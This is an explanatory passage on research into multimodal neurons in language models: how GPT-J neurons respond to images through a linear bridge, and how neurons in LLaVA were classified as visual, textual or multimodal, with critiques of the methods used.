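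CLIP learned from images and captions together, but neurons that respond to both can also appear in a model whose two halves learned separately. Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) reported this in *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*. Their model combined an image encoder that had never seen text with GPT-J, a language model that had never seen an image. Other researchers had joined the two with a single linear layer, which they trained on captioned images while leaving both halves unchanged.

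One might expect that layer to translate pictures into words. But when the team looked up the words closest to its output, they matched the image no better than words chosen at random. The translation seemed to happen inside GPT-J. To find the neurons responsible, the team scored each one on a given word of the caption:

score = activation × effect of a small change in activation on the word's score

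This is a quick estimate of how much the word's score would fall if the researchers deleted the neuron. They also worked out which words each neuron makes more likely when it fires. One neuron that was active on the parts of images showing horses made GPT-J more likely to write "horses", "racing" and "ponies". Only about half of the highest-scoring neurons promoted mostly recognisable English words, and the researchers based their descriptions on those neurons.

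The team then deleted neurons in order of their score. Deleting up to 6,400 of them, or 1.4 per cent of GPT-J's about 459,000 feed-forward neurons, lowered the probability of the chosen caption word by 80 per cent on average. Deleting as many random neurons from the same layers had little effect. The team had picked the neurons for each image by their estimated effect on that word, so a large drop mainly confirms that the estimate works. It does not show that each neuron stands for one concept, and 6,400 neurons are too many to support a claim about any single one.

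The result weakens one explanation of OpenAI's finding, because it shows that a neuron can respond to both pictures and words without the network having learned from the two together. GPT-J's horse neuron presumably promoted words about horses before anyone connected the image encoder, so the linear layer only had to let pictures of horses activate it.

Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, examined all 352,256 feed-forward neurons in the language half of LLaVA. They ran 23,000 images with detailed descriptions through the model and kept the 50 examples that activated each neuron most. They scaled activations from 0 to 10 and counted an example as visual if more than four image patches exceeded 2, and as textual if more than two words or parts of words exceeded 3. An example could be both. They then classified each neuron as visual,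 textual or multimodal based on its mix of examples. Multimodal neurons usually responded to the same thing in images and text. For example, one fired on the doughnuts in a photograph and on the word "doughnuts" in its description.

These labels depend on the chosen thresholds and on each neuron's strongest examples, so they have the same weakness as OpenAI's galleries. Every description also matched its image, and LLaVA's attention heads can carry information from the picture to the words that follow it. A neuron that fires on the word "doughnuts" may therefore be responding partly to the doughnuts in the photograph. Pairing the same description with a picture of something else would show how much of the response comes from the word.
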